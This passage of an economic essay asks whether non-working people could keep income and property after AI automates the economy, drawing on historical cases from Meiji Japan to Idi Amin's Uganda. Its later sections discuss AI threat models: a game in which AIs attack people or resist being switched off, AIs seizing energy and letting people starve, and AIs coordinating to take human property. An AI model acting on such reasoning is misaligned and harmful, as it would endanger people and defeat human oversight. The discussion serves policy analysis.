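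Letting someone live on a plot costs its owner whatever else he could have earned from it. Suppose $4,000 of the $20,000 living standard pays for land and energy and $16,000 pays for things that machines can make more of. If output grows a hundredfold and the price of land and energy rises just as fast, the land and energy will cost $400,000 a year. The whole living standard will then cost $416,000, or about 4% of output per head instead of 0.2%. In the second table above, a payer would honor at most $300,300, so he would refuse.

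That is still a much smaller burden than the original 20%, and it would be smaller again if land and energy prices rose more slowly than output. But part of every living-standard claim behaves like a share claim, and becomes more tempting to break as the economy grows.

Competition for land has already begun on a small scale. American solar developers often pay farmers several times the usual rent for their fields, and the farmers are happy to take it. A farmer who owns her field can refuse or name her price, but a tenant can't, and neither can someone whose monthly payment is too small to outbid a data center for electricity.

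Conflict models differ on whether more valuable property attracts more attacks. In the basic model of *Economics of Conflict*, doubling the value of the prize doubles what the two sides spend on weapons. In Grossman's model the value of the prize makes no difference, because richer resources raise the rewards of production as much as those of theft. The incentive to attack therefore depends on whether other people's land becomes more attractive compared with everything else the machines could be doing, as it probably would in a crowded economy.

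A payer could keep everyone alive on far less land than people now use. At the density of Paris, the world's population would fit into an area about the size of California. Food grown in factories would free most farmland. But a farming family moved into a good apartment in such a city would lose its land, even if it lived better than before. As it became cheaper to keep people comfortable, an owner might gain more by moving them.

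Energy is less of a constraint at first. People now use about 20 trillion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the ground. But if total use rose a hundredfold and the power came from nuclear plants, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Someone would then have to ration energy, and non-producers would have little influence over who got it.

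In the long run, expansion into space could make the problem much easier to solve. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an economy that used most of that light would lose very little by leaving the Earth's share to non-producers. Non-producers would face the most danger before then, if machines could already use nearly all of the Earth's land and energy but could not yet easily get more elsewhere.

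### Why an early signature isn't enough

People have far more leverage now than they would have after the Transition, so they could demand generous terms today and put them in a contract or a law. But the payer decides whether to honor the agreement when the payment falls due, so only the size of W and F on that day matters, even if they may have been large when he signed. In the example based on Powell's model, the owners could have sincerely promised people half of all future output, and everyone would still have known that the owners could take more than half by force a year later.

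People could threaten to punish a broken promise at the next opportunity. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson show that such threats let rulers avoid giving up power in somewhat more cases, by making rulers' promises easier to believe. The threat works only if another opportunity is likely. In a later paper on territorial disputes, Grossman notes that governments rarely leave a border unfortified, even when they settle it peacefully.

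Early agreements can still help in other ways. People can spend the money they receive before the shift on things that are hard to take back, such as education or medical treatment. An early agreement can also raise P by giving lenders, foreign governments or other companies a reason to object to a default. It might raise G a little too, since officials who have sent out payments for twenty years may come to see them as normal.

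An agreement could also cover power itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising country doesn't reassure its neighbors by agreeing to limit its future strength, as some countries have done by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can negotiate over what determines their power. For people facing the Transition, that would mean bargaining over who controls the data centers, the robots and the automated police, as well as the size of the monthly check. The owners would have to agree while they still needed workers, and they would be giving up the advantage that made their promise to keep paying doubtful.

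## What happened to claims on paper after their holders lost power?

In theory, an early agreement binds a payer only while somebody can punish them for breaking it. Japan's samurai, India's princes, Native Americans, Germany's royal families and the Māori of New Zealand have all experienced something close to this. Each group once had armed force, or services that a government could not do without, and each lost that power but kept a formal claim to income or property.

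This description excludes minorities whose property governments seized while their work was still valuable. Britain's aristocracy would fit it, but its losses came mostly from dilution and taxes.

Five well-known cases can show how governments get out of promises, how long it takes them and which protections fail. They cannot show how often such claims fail. Disputes leave more records than pensions paid on time for a century, so cases drawn from history books probably include too many failures.

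### Japan's samurai

Until 1868 the samurai, hereditary warriors who made up about 5% of Japan's population, lived on yearly stipends from their lords, measured in rice. That year a group of mostly low-ranking samurai overthrew the country's military ruler and set up a central government under the emperor. In 1871 the new government abolished the lords' domains and took over their taxes and the duty to pay the stipends. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* puts the stipends at between a quarter and a third of government spending.

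No court could make the government pay the samurai. Their real protection was that they were the army, and in 1873 the government began to conscript commoners.

*The Samurai Disestablished*, by Sakeda and Akita, describes how the government had already cut the stipends of samurai who fought on the losing side almost to subsistence, and in 1869 had told the lords to reduce other samurai's stipends. The family of Abei Iwane, a samurai from the defeated north, went from 65 koku a year to 16.

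In December 1873 the Japanese government offered samurai with small stipends six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, if they gave up the stipend permanently. According to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)*, the aim was to reduce payments from the treasury. Within three years 94,656 samurai had accepted. One samurai, Abei, complained that his governor was stopping him from accepting. He thought it unfair for samurai to live on other people's taxes, and wrote that a man with unearned income "deprives someone in his country of a day's labor." His complaint shows that even some recipients doubted their claim, though his argument would be much weaker if nobody's labor were needed.

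In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory, replacing the remaining stipends with bonds worth 174 million yen on a scale that favored poorer holders. The examples below use Basco and Tang's figures for hereditary stipends.

| Yearly stipend | Value of the bond | Interest rate | New yearly income | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yen | 280 yen | 7% | 19.60 yen | 98% |
| 120 yen | 1,320 yen | 6% | 79.20 yen | 66% |
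| 6,000 yen | 42,000 yen | 5% | 2,100 yen | 35% |
| 80,000 yen | 400,000 yen | 5% | 20,000 yen | 25% |

A stipend passed from father to son, but interest on a bond stopped once the government repaid it. Many poor samurai had also lost most of their income before 1876. At the rice prices in Abei's region, a stipend of 16 koku was worth about 55 yen a year, and the bond that replaced it would have paid 46 yen. A family whose stipend had already been cut from 65 koku to 16 would have been left with an income worth about 13. Across the country, yearly payments fell 63%, from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the conversion.

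Samurai in several regions revolted. The largest revolt, according to Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the Meiji government. A largely conscript army defeated his roughly 30,000 men in about seven months.

The government printed much of the money it needed for the war. By 1880 the price of rice had nearly doubled, so the interest on a bond bought about half as much food. Some of the former lords had sided with the government, and a bank that 480 of them founded lent it 15 million yen, according to *External Equilibrium and Internal Convertibility* (Patrick, 1965). The paper also quotes an estimate that the original owners sold two thirds of the bonds within ten years, mostly at low prices.

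Yet the government did repay the bonds, finishing with the 7% bonds in 1891 and the rest in 1906. Prices had also come down again in the early 1880s. A lord who could afford to wait got everything the law of 1876 had promised him, but a poor samurai who had to sell his bond to buy rice in 1880 got much less.

According to Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, resistance collapsed because the government gave samurai with money or skills places in its new offices, schools and banks, and kept them out of the army, which left the rest with few leaders. The economist Saumitra Jha adds, in Stanford GSB's *Saumitra Jha*, that bond owners wanted the government to survive because their bonds would have been nearly worthless if it had fallen. Many former samurai then campaigned peacefully for a constitution.

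After the Transition, a government could still hand out bonds to keep people loyal, but it would have no jobs to offer. Many samurai became teachers or policemen after losing their income, an option non-producers would not have.

### India's princes

Unlike the samurai, India's princes had a constitution to rely on. When Britain left India in 1947, more than 550 princes ruled about half of the country's territory. Within about two years they had handed over their states, along with their armies and tax revenues. V. P. Menon, the official who negotiated most of the agreements, later wrote that the new government also received 770 million rupees in cash and investments.

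In return the government promised each ruler a privy purse, a yearly tax-free payment to him and his successors. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses and charged them directly to the government's main account, so Parliament did not have to approve them every year. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister in charge, told the assembly drafting the constitution that failing to pay would be a breach of faith.

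The purses came to about 58 million rupees a year at first. The government usually reduced a purse when an heir took over, and by 1970 the total had fallen to about 48 million. Consumer prices had more than doubled by then, so the purses had already lost well over half their purchasing power.

By then some princes were backing opposition parties, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to abolish the purses in the name of equality. In September 1970 the lower house of Parliament passed the necessary amendment. The upper house voted for it by 149 to 75, one vote short of the required two thirds. The next day the president withdrew official recognition from every ruler, which stopped the payments.

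Some of the princes sued. In December the Supreme Court decided by nine votes to two that the president could choose between rival heirs to a title but could not abolish all the rulers at once. Gandhi called an early election and won 352 of 518 seats. Several princes ran against her party, and a few won, but the Nawab of Pataudi, a former captain of the national cricket team, got barely 5% of the vote in his district. Parliament then gave itself explicit power to change any part of the constitution. In December 1971, about a year after the princes won in court, it passed the 26th Amendment, which abolished the purses without compensation.

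The purses cost far less than 1% of the central government's revenue, so this case counts against the idea that the powerful will keep paying if it is cheap. In the previous section's condition for payment, G, the payer's own wish to pay, was negative for Gandhi's government because ending the purses won votes. When G is negative, even a tiny payment will end unless something else protects it. Many people with inherited wealth are unpopular, as the princes were. A basic income that nearly every voter received would probably not be unpopular, but a payment to a resented minority could be.

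Even so, the princes got something for signing. At a discount rate of 5%, the first 22 years of a fixed payment are worth about two thirds as much as the same payment made forever. They also kept their private property, including palaces that some of them turned into hotels. A prince with a palace could manage after the payments stopped, but someone who lived on a monthly payment would still need it as much in the twenty-third year as in the first.

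### Native American land in trust

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, at first partly because it needed them as allies and feared them as enemies. The nations gave up most of their land, and the government guaranteed them the rest and often promised them goods or money every year. By the 1880s the army had defeated nearly all of the nations.

In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which let the president divide reservations into private plots. The usual plot was 160 acres for the head of a family. The government would hold it in trust for 25 years, during which the family could neither sell it nor lose it for unpaid taxes. The government could sell any leftover land to settlers.

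Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa and their neighbors could not lose any more land unless three quarters of their adult men agreed. When Congress divided their reservation without enough valid signatures, the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In 1903 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty and that judges had to presume it had acted in good faith. The ruling left Native Americans dependent on Congress, and most of them could not vote in congressional elections until they became citizens in 1924. Some states kept them from voting until 1948 or later.

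In 1906 Congress also let officials end a family's trust early if they judged the owner competent. The owner then owed property tax, and many sold their plots or lost them for unpaid taxes. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped the division of reservations and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Most of the loss was "surplus" land that went to settlers, but about 27 million acres came from the plots that the law had set aside for Native owners.

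The ban on selling was meant to prevent the kind of loss that happened with Russia's vouchers, and it worked while it applied. But the officials who enforced the ban could also lift it, and they often did when settlers wanted the land.

The government leased the plots still in trust to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and paid the rent into accounts in the owners' names. When an owner died, his heirs shared the plot, and their heirs shared it again. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that had 439 owners and brought in $1,080 a year. A third of the owners got less than five cents each a year, while the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year on the paperwork.

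Officials lost records and could not say how much money the accounts should have held. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet nation in Montana, sued on behalf of hundreds of thousands of account holders in the case that became *Cobell v. Salazar*. Her lawyers argued at a 2008 trial that the government owed $47 billion. The judge set the amount at $456 million, and a higher court threw out that decision.

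In December 2009 the two sides settled for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, most of whom got between $1,000 and $2,000. The other $1.9 billion was mainly to buy tiny shares of land from willing owners and give them to the tribes. Payments began in December 2012, more than a year after Cobell died.

The whole settlement was 7% of the amount the plaintiffs had asked for, and the part for account holders was 3% of that amount. The settlement was also more than seven times the judge's figure, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The party that owed the money also kept the accounts, so the owners could not prove how much was missing. The same could happen to people who depend on a public fund or a company's compute allowance, unless someone else also keeps records.

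### Germany's former royal families

In the revolution of November 1918, Germany's emperor and the kings, dukes and princes who ruled its states lost their thrones. Most of the new state governments seized the royal estates but did not formally take ownership of them. The constitution of 1919 allowed governments to take property only by law and for the public good, and required compensation unless a national law said otherwise. The state governments therefore had to negotiate with the families or fight them in court.

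Most of the German judges had begun their careers under the monarchy, and many of their rulings favored the former ruling families. The state of Gotha had taken its duke's property by law in 1919 without paying for it. In 1925 Germany's highest court struck down the law, and the family got back forests and farms worth about 37 million gold marks.

Millions of Germans had lost their savings in the inflation of 1923, and rulings like this one made many of them furious. The Communists and Social Democrats proposed a law to take all the royal property without compensation and spend the proceeds on people such as the unemployed, disabled veterans and war widows. More than 12 million people signed a petition for it. Parliament rejected the proposal, so it went to a national referendum.

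The law failed even though about 14.5 million people voted for it on June 20, 1926, and fewer than 600,000 voted against it. President Paul von Hindenburg, who had been the emperor's top general, had taken the position that it would change the constitution, so it needed the support of half of all eligible voters, or about 20 million people. Conservative parties and the churches opposed it, and farmers heard that their own land would be taken next. The conservatives told their supporters to stay home, which also made it obvious in small towns who was voting in favor.

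That October, Prussia settled with the Hohenzollerns, the former emperor's family. The family and its side branches kept about 60% of the disputed land, some 96,000 hectares, and Prussia got the rest along with most of the palaces. In Bavaria, an earlier agreement had put part of the former king's property into a fund that still pays his descendants about €14 million a year.

Most of the Hohenzollerns' land was in eastern Germany, which the Soviet army occupied in 1945. The new authorities there took every estate of more than 100 hectares without compensation. After reunification in 1990, Germany let those seizures stand and offered only limited compensation, which it denied to families who had given the Nazis substantial support. The head of the Hohenzollern family dropped his lawsuits in 2023.

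Germany's former royal families kept their property for 27 years in the east, and have kept it for more than a century so far in the west. They had lost their armies and offices but still had allies. They also owned land and buildings outright, while India's princes depended on a yearly payment. Courts in both countries protected former rulers against a popular government, but Indira Gandhi could get the votes to change the constitution and the German left could not.

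### The Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand's Māori lost far more than the German royal families, but they regained some of their claims. In 1840, about 2,000 European settlers lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori, who supplied much of the settlers' food. Taking the country by force would have been expensive, so Britain instead signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which more than 500 chiefs eventually accepted.

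The English version of the Treaty of Waitangi gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed the Māori "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries. Nearly all the chiefs signed the Māori version, in which they gave up something closer to the right to govern and kept their own authority as chiefs.

By about 1860 the settlers outnumbered the Māori. Wars over land followed, and under a law of 1863 the government confiscated more than three million acres, some of it from tribes that had not fought. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity" because he did not think the Māori had been capable of signing one. The government and settlers also bought a great deal of land, and often broke the terms of sale. Māori land is now about 5% of the country.

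Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, sold most of the island in ten deals between 1844 and 1864. It expected the government to set aside enough land for its people and build schools and hospitals, but the government mostly did not. The tribe began petitioning in 1849. In 1944 parliament granted it £10,000 a year for 30 years, with no adjustment for inflation.

In 1975, after decades of protest, parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. At first it could examine only new breaches, but a 1985 law let it examine those going back to 1840. The tribunal can usually only make recommendations. In 1987, however, the Court of Appeal relied on a reference to the treaty in a recent law to stop the government from transferring public land to state companies before protecting Māori claims.

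The government then settled with Waikato-Tainui, a group of tribes on the North Island, for NZ$170 million in 1995, and with Ngāi Tahu for the same amount in 1998. Advisers had put Ngāi Tahu's losses at NZ$12 billion or more, so by that estimate it got back less than 2%. Both groups had also negotiated a share of any amount by which the government's settlements with all tribes exceeded NZ$1 billion in 1994 money. Waikato-Tainui's share was about 17% and Ngāi Tahu's about 16%. The total passed that level around 2012, and the government has been making extra payments since.

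The Māori population had grown from about 42,000 in 1896 to around 400,000 by the 1980s, and most of it had moved to the cities, where employers needed workers. Māori voters elected their own members of parliament. When a party in the governing coalition tried to redefine the treaty's principles by law, more than 40,000 people marched to parliament in November 2024. Parliament rejected the bill the following April by 112 votes to 11.

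The Māori recovered their claims by first regaining some of the leverage they had lost, including labor leverage. People would find it much harder to regain leverage after the Transition.

### Comparing the five cases

| Claim | Guarantor | Time before the main loss | Method | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipends | None, apart from the government that owed them | 5 years (1871–1876) | Change of law, then inflation | About 37% of yearly payments, and less for those who sold their bonds |
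| Indian privy purses | The constitution and the Supreme Court | About 22 years (1949–1971) | Inflation, then a constitutional amendment | No payments after 1971, but private property |
| Native American land and accounts | The government as trustee, and the courts much later | Up to 47 years for the land (1887–1934) | Change of law, tax sales and mismanagement | About a third of the land, and 3% to 7% of the money claimed |
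| German royal property | The courts, the constitution and political allies | 27 years in the east (1918–1945), no comparable loss in the west | Seizure under Soviet occupation | About 60% of the Hohenzollerns' disputed land in 1926, and little of it after 1945 |
| Māori land | Nobody before 1975, then a tribunal and the courts | About 23 years to the first large confiscations (1840–1863) | Breach, confiscation and unfair purchases | About 5% of the land, and under 2% of Ngāi Tahu's estimated losses |

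The percentages measure different things, so they rank the cases only roughly. The number of years is also of limited use, because governments acted when they had the power and a reason to, such as a budget problem in Japan or an election in India.

In most cases the government changed the law instead of openly breaking it. Courts that enforce contracts offer little protection against this, because by the time the holder sues, the law no longer supports her. The German families did best because their opponents had far less support than they needed to change the rules.

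Breaking a promise and repealing it also had different consequences later. New Zealand's governments ignored the treaty for most of a century but never canceled it, and judges could still apply its principles in 1987. The American government mismanaged its trust accounts but remained the trustee, so Cobell could sue it for breach of duty. India's amendment left the princes with no claim to revive, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. A claim that survives in writing can be worthless for generations and still become valuable again if its holders recover some power.

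Property that people already held usually outlasted payments they were still owed. The Indian princes kept their palaces after losing their privy purses, and the Bavarian royal family's fund still owns assets. Native American plots were the exception, because many owners lost them when they could not afford the taxes. Homeowners without wages would run the same risk.

Wealth helped in every case. Rich holders could wait for a bond to mature, hire lawyers or find allies, while poor holders had to accept whatever the government or a buyer offered. Even if a government gave everyone equal claims, richer people would probably keep more of theirs.

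### How far the comparison holds

All five groups were minorities. About one in twenty people in Japan belonged to a samurai family, and by 1890 fewer than one in two hundred people in the United States were Native American. Most of these people could not vote when they suffered their main losses, and Japan had no national parliament until 1890. India's princes could vote, but there were only a few hundred of them. In a Transition, nearly everyone would be a non-producer, and a government that had to win elections could not treat them as Gandhi treated the princes.

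None of the cases therefore shows what happens to a claim that most voters hold. Hungary's and Poland's pension accounts and Alaska's dividend come closer, and in those cases people lost only part of what they were counting on. Perhaps a voting majority tends to lose only part of its claim, while a minority can lose all of it, but a few examples are weak evidence for this.

The German case may be more relevant from the voters' side than from the owners'. If a few people owned most of the capital after the Transition, everyone else would be in much the same position as the 14.5 million Germans who voted to take the royal estates. Nearly everyone who took part voted that way, but the owners still won with the help of a high threshold, friendly judges and a president who had served the old ruler. Strong property protection would keep a non-producer's few shares safe, but it would also make it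 harder for people without shares to vote themselves any.

The comparison is also too optimistic because these groups lost their power in societies where most other people still had bargaining power from their work. Governments had to keep courts, schools and a working economy going for everyone else, and members of the weakened groups could use them too. Cobell, for example, could sue in a federal court that the country needed anyway.

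## Would property law protect the weakest owners because it protects everyone?

After the Transition, a country might no longer need to keep courts for most people, but the owners of the machines might still want courts to settle their disputes with each other. Those courts could protect small owners too. A retired teacher's shares and a billionaire's shares are recorded in the same kind of register, under the same law. If the billionaire had the teacher's shares canceled, every other shareholder would see that shares can be canceled.

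If this is right, small owners would be safe even if no powerful person cared about them. P, the loss that third parties would impose on someone who took a small owner's property, would be large because the third parties would be defending themselves.

### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. Strong owners, whether people or AIs, need a system that protects their property from one another.
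2. The same rules cover weak owners.
3. Taking from weak owners would make strong owners' property less secure.
4. Strong owners would lose more from this insecurity than they would gain from the taking.
5. The owners who would lose can stop or punish anyone who tries it.

Even a small risk to their own property would make it unprofitable for richer owners to seize what poorer owners have. The poorer half of American households hold about 1% of household-owned listed stock, so seizing all of it would increase the richer half's holdings by only about 1%. The richer half would lose more than they gained, on average, if the seizure raised their chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

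One rich person acting alone would have much more to gain. Someone who owned 1% of the stock could double his fortune by taking the poorer half's shares, while other owners would bear most of the insecurity he caused. Those owners would have to stop him, and the rich ones usually have the lawyers and political friends to do so.

The argument covers only what people already own, so a family without assets gets nothing from it unless it also applies to taxes and the payments they fund.

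### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she cares much more about whether the local people will respect her property than whether they share her values. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a passage in which Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

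Real countries don't always meet that condition. Thailand attracts many foreign retirees but generally doesn't let foreigners own land, and this doesn't make Thai landowners less secure. The retirees also bring money that local businesses want, and their home governments can complain if officials rob them.

Patel applies a similar idea to AIs. He thinks people's whole stake in the future depends on laws, contracts and property rights surviving, so AIs should have their own reasons to stay within them. He writes that if Peru wanted a lasting agreement with China, it would arrange rewards for keeping the agreement and penalties for breaking it, rather than try to make every future Chinese leader love Peru. He expects AI companies that obey the law to grow faster than any that leave the legal system, because they could lease factories and buy electricity from people instead of building everything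 themselves. This gives people some leverage early on, but it would shrink as AI companies built their own factories.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, wants AIs to own property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs would come to rely on the property system and would not kill people or steal from them, because doing so would undermine something extremely valuable to them. Today's AIs own nothing, so they would lose nothing directly if property law collapsed.

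AIs with property might also expect newer models to overtake them, much as people expect to grow old, and so have a reason to want a rule protecting owners who have fallen behind. But a rule protecting only AIs would serve them just as well. Letting AIs own property would also speed up the dilution that Millidge describes. Zvi expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital even if they respect what people own.

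Trammell and Ho use taxes to describe how owners enforce the law against each other. If a rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. The others keep paying because the same system would punish them if they stopped. Transfers to people who don't work could continue this way for as long as the owners complied.

But owners could also lower the tax together. Suppose 100 owners each owe $1 million a year to support everyone else. An owner who cheats saves $1 million, and the other 99 have a reason to catch him. If all 100 persuade the legislature to halve the tax, each saves $500,000 without breaking the law. Policing one another makes owners obey whatever law exists, but doesn't stop them from replacing it with one they like better.

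Trammell and Ho see the same weakness in an arrangement without any government, in which robot owners would cooperate only with other owners who made a yearly gift to the rest of the population. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end the gifts. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

### A game between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein use game theory to argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Their model has two players, people and AIs. The AIs have somewhat different goals from people and are strong enough to be dangerous, but not to be sure of winning. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Switching the AIs off or retraining them counts as an attack by people.

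| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, people get 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs get 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

People could try to avoid this by giving AIs a right not to be deleted. In the model, AIs that worked for people under this protection would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 from mutual attack, and people would get 3,500. Salib and Goldstein don't trust this solution. It fails if attacking a passive opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, because any right generous enough to satisfy the AIs would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring them. More importantly, people would give something up by honoring the right and get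 nothing in return, so the AIs would expect them to withdraw it.

A basic income would face the same problem if people were the weaker side.

They put more faith in trade. Suppose courts enforce bargains, such as an exchange of computing power for a new vaccine, and each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep trading and to respect the property and contracts that make trade possible.

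Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people place on later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But more exchanges aren't always enough, because the total value of later exchanges may never reach 5,000. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless series of daily exchanges would be worth about 22,000 today, but a weekly series only about 3,200. The model's numbers are invented, so this doesn't show that trade would fail, but peace in the model depends on frequent trade and patient players.

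It also depends on nobody knowing when trade will end. If both sides know the date of the last exchange, each expects the other to attack right afterward and would gain by attacking first. The other side can work this out and attack earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until both have reason to attack now. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that trade has no fixed end, but the Transition could give it one.

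### What people would have left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights for AIs would not protect people who had nothing to offer. The AIs would then do best by seizing what people owned. Having land and other resources to sell would protect people only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. A family that lived by selling its assets would become less safe as it ran out of them.

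They think human work might stay useful for a long time. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She pays an accountant $300 to do it instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. If AIs were short of computer chips, they might likewise hire people for simple jobs and save the chips for work they valued more.

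Whether property law would protect the weakest owners depends on what is scarce. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein write that if AIs were short of energy, their incentive would be to seize all power production and let people starve.

Human work could also stay useful without paying enough to live on. A lawyer pays an accountant because she can't do both jobs at once, but an AI can run another copy of itself. It would pay a person no more for an hour's work than the chips and electricity to do the same work would cost. If that cost were ten cents, an hour of human work would sell for at most ten cents.

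Salib and Goldstein also point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property in countries where they can't vote. Their explanation is that these countries benefit from doing business with such outsiders and would lose those benefits if they taxed them very heavily. That reason would apply much less to non-producers, who would own property but have little business to offer.

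Salib and Goldstein cite many studies that link trade to peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. The trial suggests that a financial stake can change people's politics, which is encouraging for Assadi's proposal. But the Indian evidence comes from groups that had goods to sell each other.

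The game has only one AI player, so it can't show whether AIs would defend people's property out of fear for their own. Salib and Goldstein find it plausible that copies of one system with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker. Such copies would not need property law among themselves, so they could take from people without making their own holdings less secure. Hanson's and Assadi's arguments work only if several AIs, or several human owners, distrust each other.

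### Could the strong ignore the law or rewrite it?

Yudkowsky objects that property is a human convention and that AIs far stronger than people would have no reason to care about it. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he doesn't see why anyone would expect ownership to survive a change this large, because it has not reliably survived large changes in the past.

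A convention can still restrain powerful people. Judges, police officers and soldiers mostly follow written law because each expects the others to, and Salib and Goldstein argue that an official who departs from it alone can expect a penalty. This is a good reason to think that a single billionaire or company couldn't ignore property law. The argument is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, because AIs that could do without human judges and police would have little to fear from human conventions. It also fails if the powerful agree on a new convention that leaves out weak owners.

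Jan Kulveit thinks the state would eventually help them do this, because people who had lost their wealth and their capacity for violence would also lose control of the state. A government that answered to AIs, or to a few owners, could keep property law but change whom it covered. Zvi expects AIs to coordinate at some point to take what people own while respecting each other's property. He writes that this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

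Animals already live alongside a property system that excludes them. Companies buy and sell forests with secure legal titles, and when a company clears its forest, the animals lose their homes but no landowner feels less secure. Animals can't sue, make contracts, or organize to resist. People would be in a better position at first, because they already own property and courts hear their cases.

But secure property systems have excluded people too. Englishmen's property was very secure at a time when, under common law, a married woman's money and wages generally belonged to her husband. Parliament changed those rules in 1870 and 1882. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Congress could not ban slavery from federal territories, partly because a ban would violate slaveholders' property rights. Protecting owners in this way directly harmed the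 people whom the law treated as property.

A law can harm the weakest owners even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a government charged $2,000 a year for every investment account. The charge would take all the income from a $40,000 account that earned 5%, but a billionaire would hardly notice it. Rich owners would have no reason to fear that they were next, because they would already be paying the same charge. Property taxes had a similar effect on many Native American families after officials ended the trusts that protected their land.

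### Jewish property in Germany from 1933

If seizing weak owners' property frightens strong ones, other Germans' property should have become less secure after the Nazis began to rob Jews. In 1933 about half a million Jews lived in Germany, less than 1% of the population. Most were citizens with the same property rights as anyone else.

The government took most of their property over several years, largely through tax offices and decrees. One of its main tools was a 25% tax on the assets of wealthy emigrants, which an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to keep money in the country. The Nazis lowered the threshold in 1934 and collected the tax from Jews whom they were driving out. It raised about 1 million marks in the fiscal year 1932–33 and 342 million in 1938–39. Emigrants who wanted to take out what was left had to exchange it at a state bank, where they lost 20% in early 1934 and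 96% by September 1939.

In April 1938 the government ordered Jews with assets over 5,000 marks to register them. After the pogrom that November it imposed a levy of a billion marks on Jews, and tax offices used the registrations to calculate each person's share. Officials then forced the remaining Jewish owners to sell their businesses. A decree of November 1941 took everything from Jews who lived abroad, and the government counted deportation to a ghetto or camp outside Germany as moving abroad. The Nazis murdered at least 160,000 German Jews.

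Most other German owners kept their property. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner (2006) conclude in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that industrial companies were generally free to choose their investments and could refuse government contracts. In the mid-1930s the government sold its stakes in several large banks to private investors. Officials also took care to protect other owners from the effects of the theft. The 1941 decree let most people who had lent money to the victims claim it from the state, up to the value of the property it had seized.

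There were exceptions. The government seized the assets of trade unions and left-wing parties, and in 1933 it forced the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and control of his companies. But a businessman who was not Jewish and stayed out of politics could reasonably expect to keep his factory.

The persecution did damage the economy. Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger studied large companies that had lost their Jewish senior managers in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (2021). The companies' share prices, dividends and profits stayed lower for years, and the total loss in market value was about 1.8% of Germany's national product. That loss came from removing skilled people, whereas expropriating people who no longer produce anything would not deprive the economy of skills that machines lacked.

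The Allies, rather than other German property owners, made Germany pay for the theft of Jewish property, after defeating it in a war it had started. They ordered the return of property in the western occupation zones, and in 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel 3 billion marks and Jewish organizations another 450 million.

### Ugandan Asians in 1972

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power the year before, gave most of Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. They were about 1% of the population and ran much of the country's trade and industry. Many had British passports. Others claimed Ugandan citizenship, but officials rejected many of their papers. Families could take only about £50 in cash. The government gave away 5,655 businesses, farms and estates, nearly all of them to individuals, including many soldiers.

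In Uganda other owners' property did become less secure. In December 1972 Amin took over dozens of British-owned companies, and his soldiers robbed and killed African Ugandans throughout his rule. The country suffered badly too. Many of the new owners sold off the stock and closed the businesses, and manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979. Britain cut off aid. Tanzania's army drove Amin out in 1979 after he invaded Tanzania. From the 1980s on, Ugandan governments let Asian owners reclaim their property, partly because foreign lenders wanted them to.

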